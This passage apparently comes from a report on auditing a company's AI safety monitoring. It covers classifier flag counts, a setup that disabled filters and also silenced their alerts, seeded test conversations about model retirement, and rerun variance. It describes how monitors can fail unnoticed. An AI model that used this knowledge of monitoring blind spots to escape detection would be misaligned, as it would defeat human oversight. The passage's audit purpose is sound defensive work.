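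A reader can see from those numbers how 1,197 flags shrank to 62 conversations, but not how many dangerous exchanges Sonnet 5 missed, so the release also needs error rates.

The same incident shows that a count of zero can be an accident of how the software was set up. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the software from recording their alerts, so a count of alerts from that traffic would have been zero however many dangerous requests the contractors had made.

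An outside group could guard against this by adding test conversations that the developer's staff can't recognize. If it mixes 500 invented conversations about model retirement into the sample, and the classifier is supposed to catch 90% of such cases, the count should rise by about 450. If it rises by only 40, something is broken. The group can then subtract its own conversations from the total before anyone publishes it.

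The rerun should use both the original sample and a new one. On the original sample, the same model and prompts should give almost the same count. On a new sample, the count will differ somewhat by chance. If the first million conversations produced 10,890 flags, a second million from the same period should usually produce between about 10,600 and 11,180. That range would be somewhat wider if a few heavy users account for many of the flags. A count of 14,000 would suggest that the two samples came from different kinds of traffic, and the outside group could start by comparing which accounts each sample excluded.
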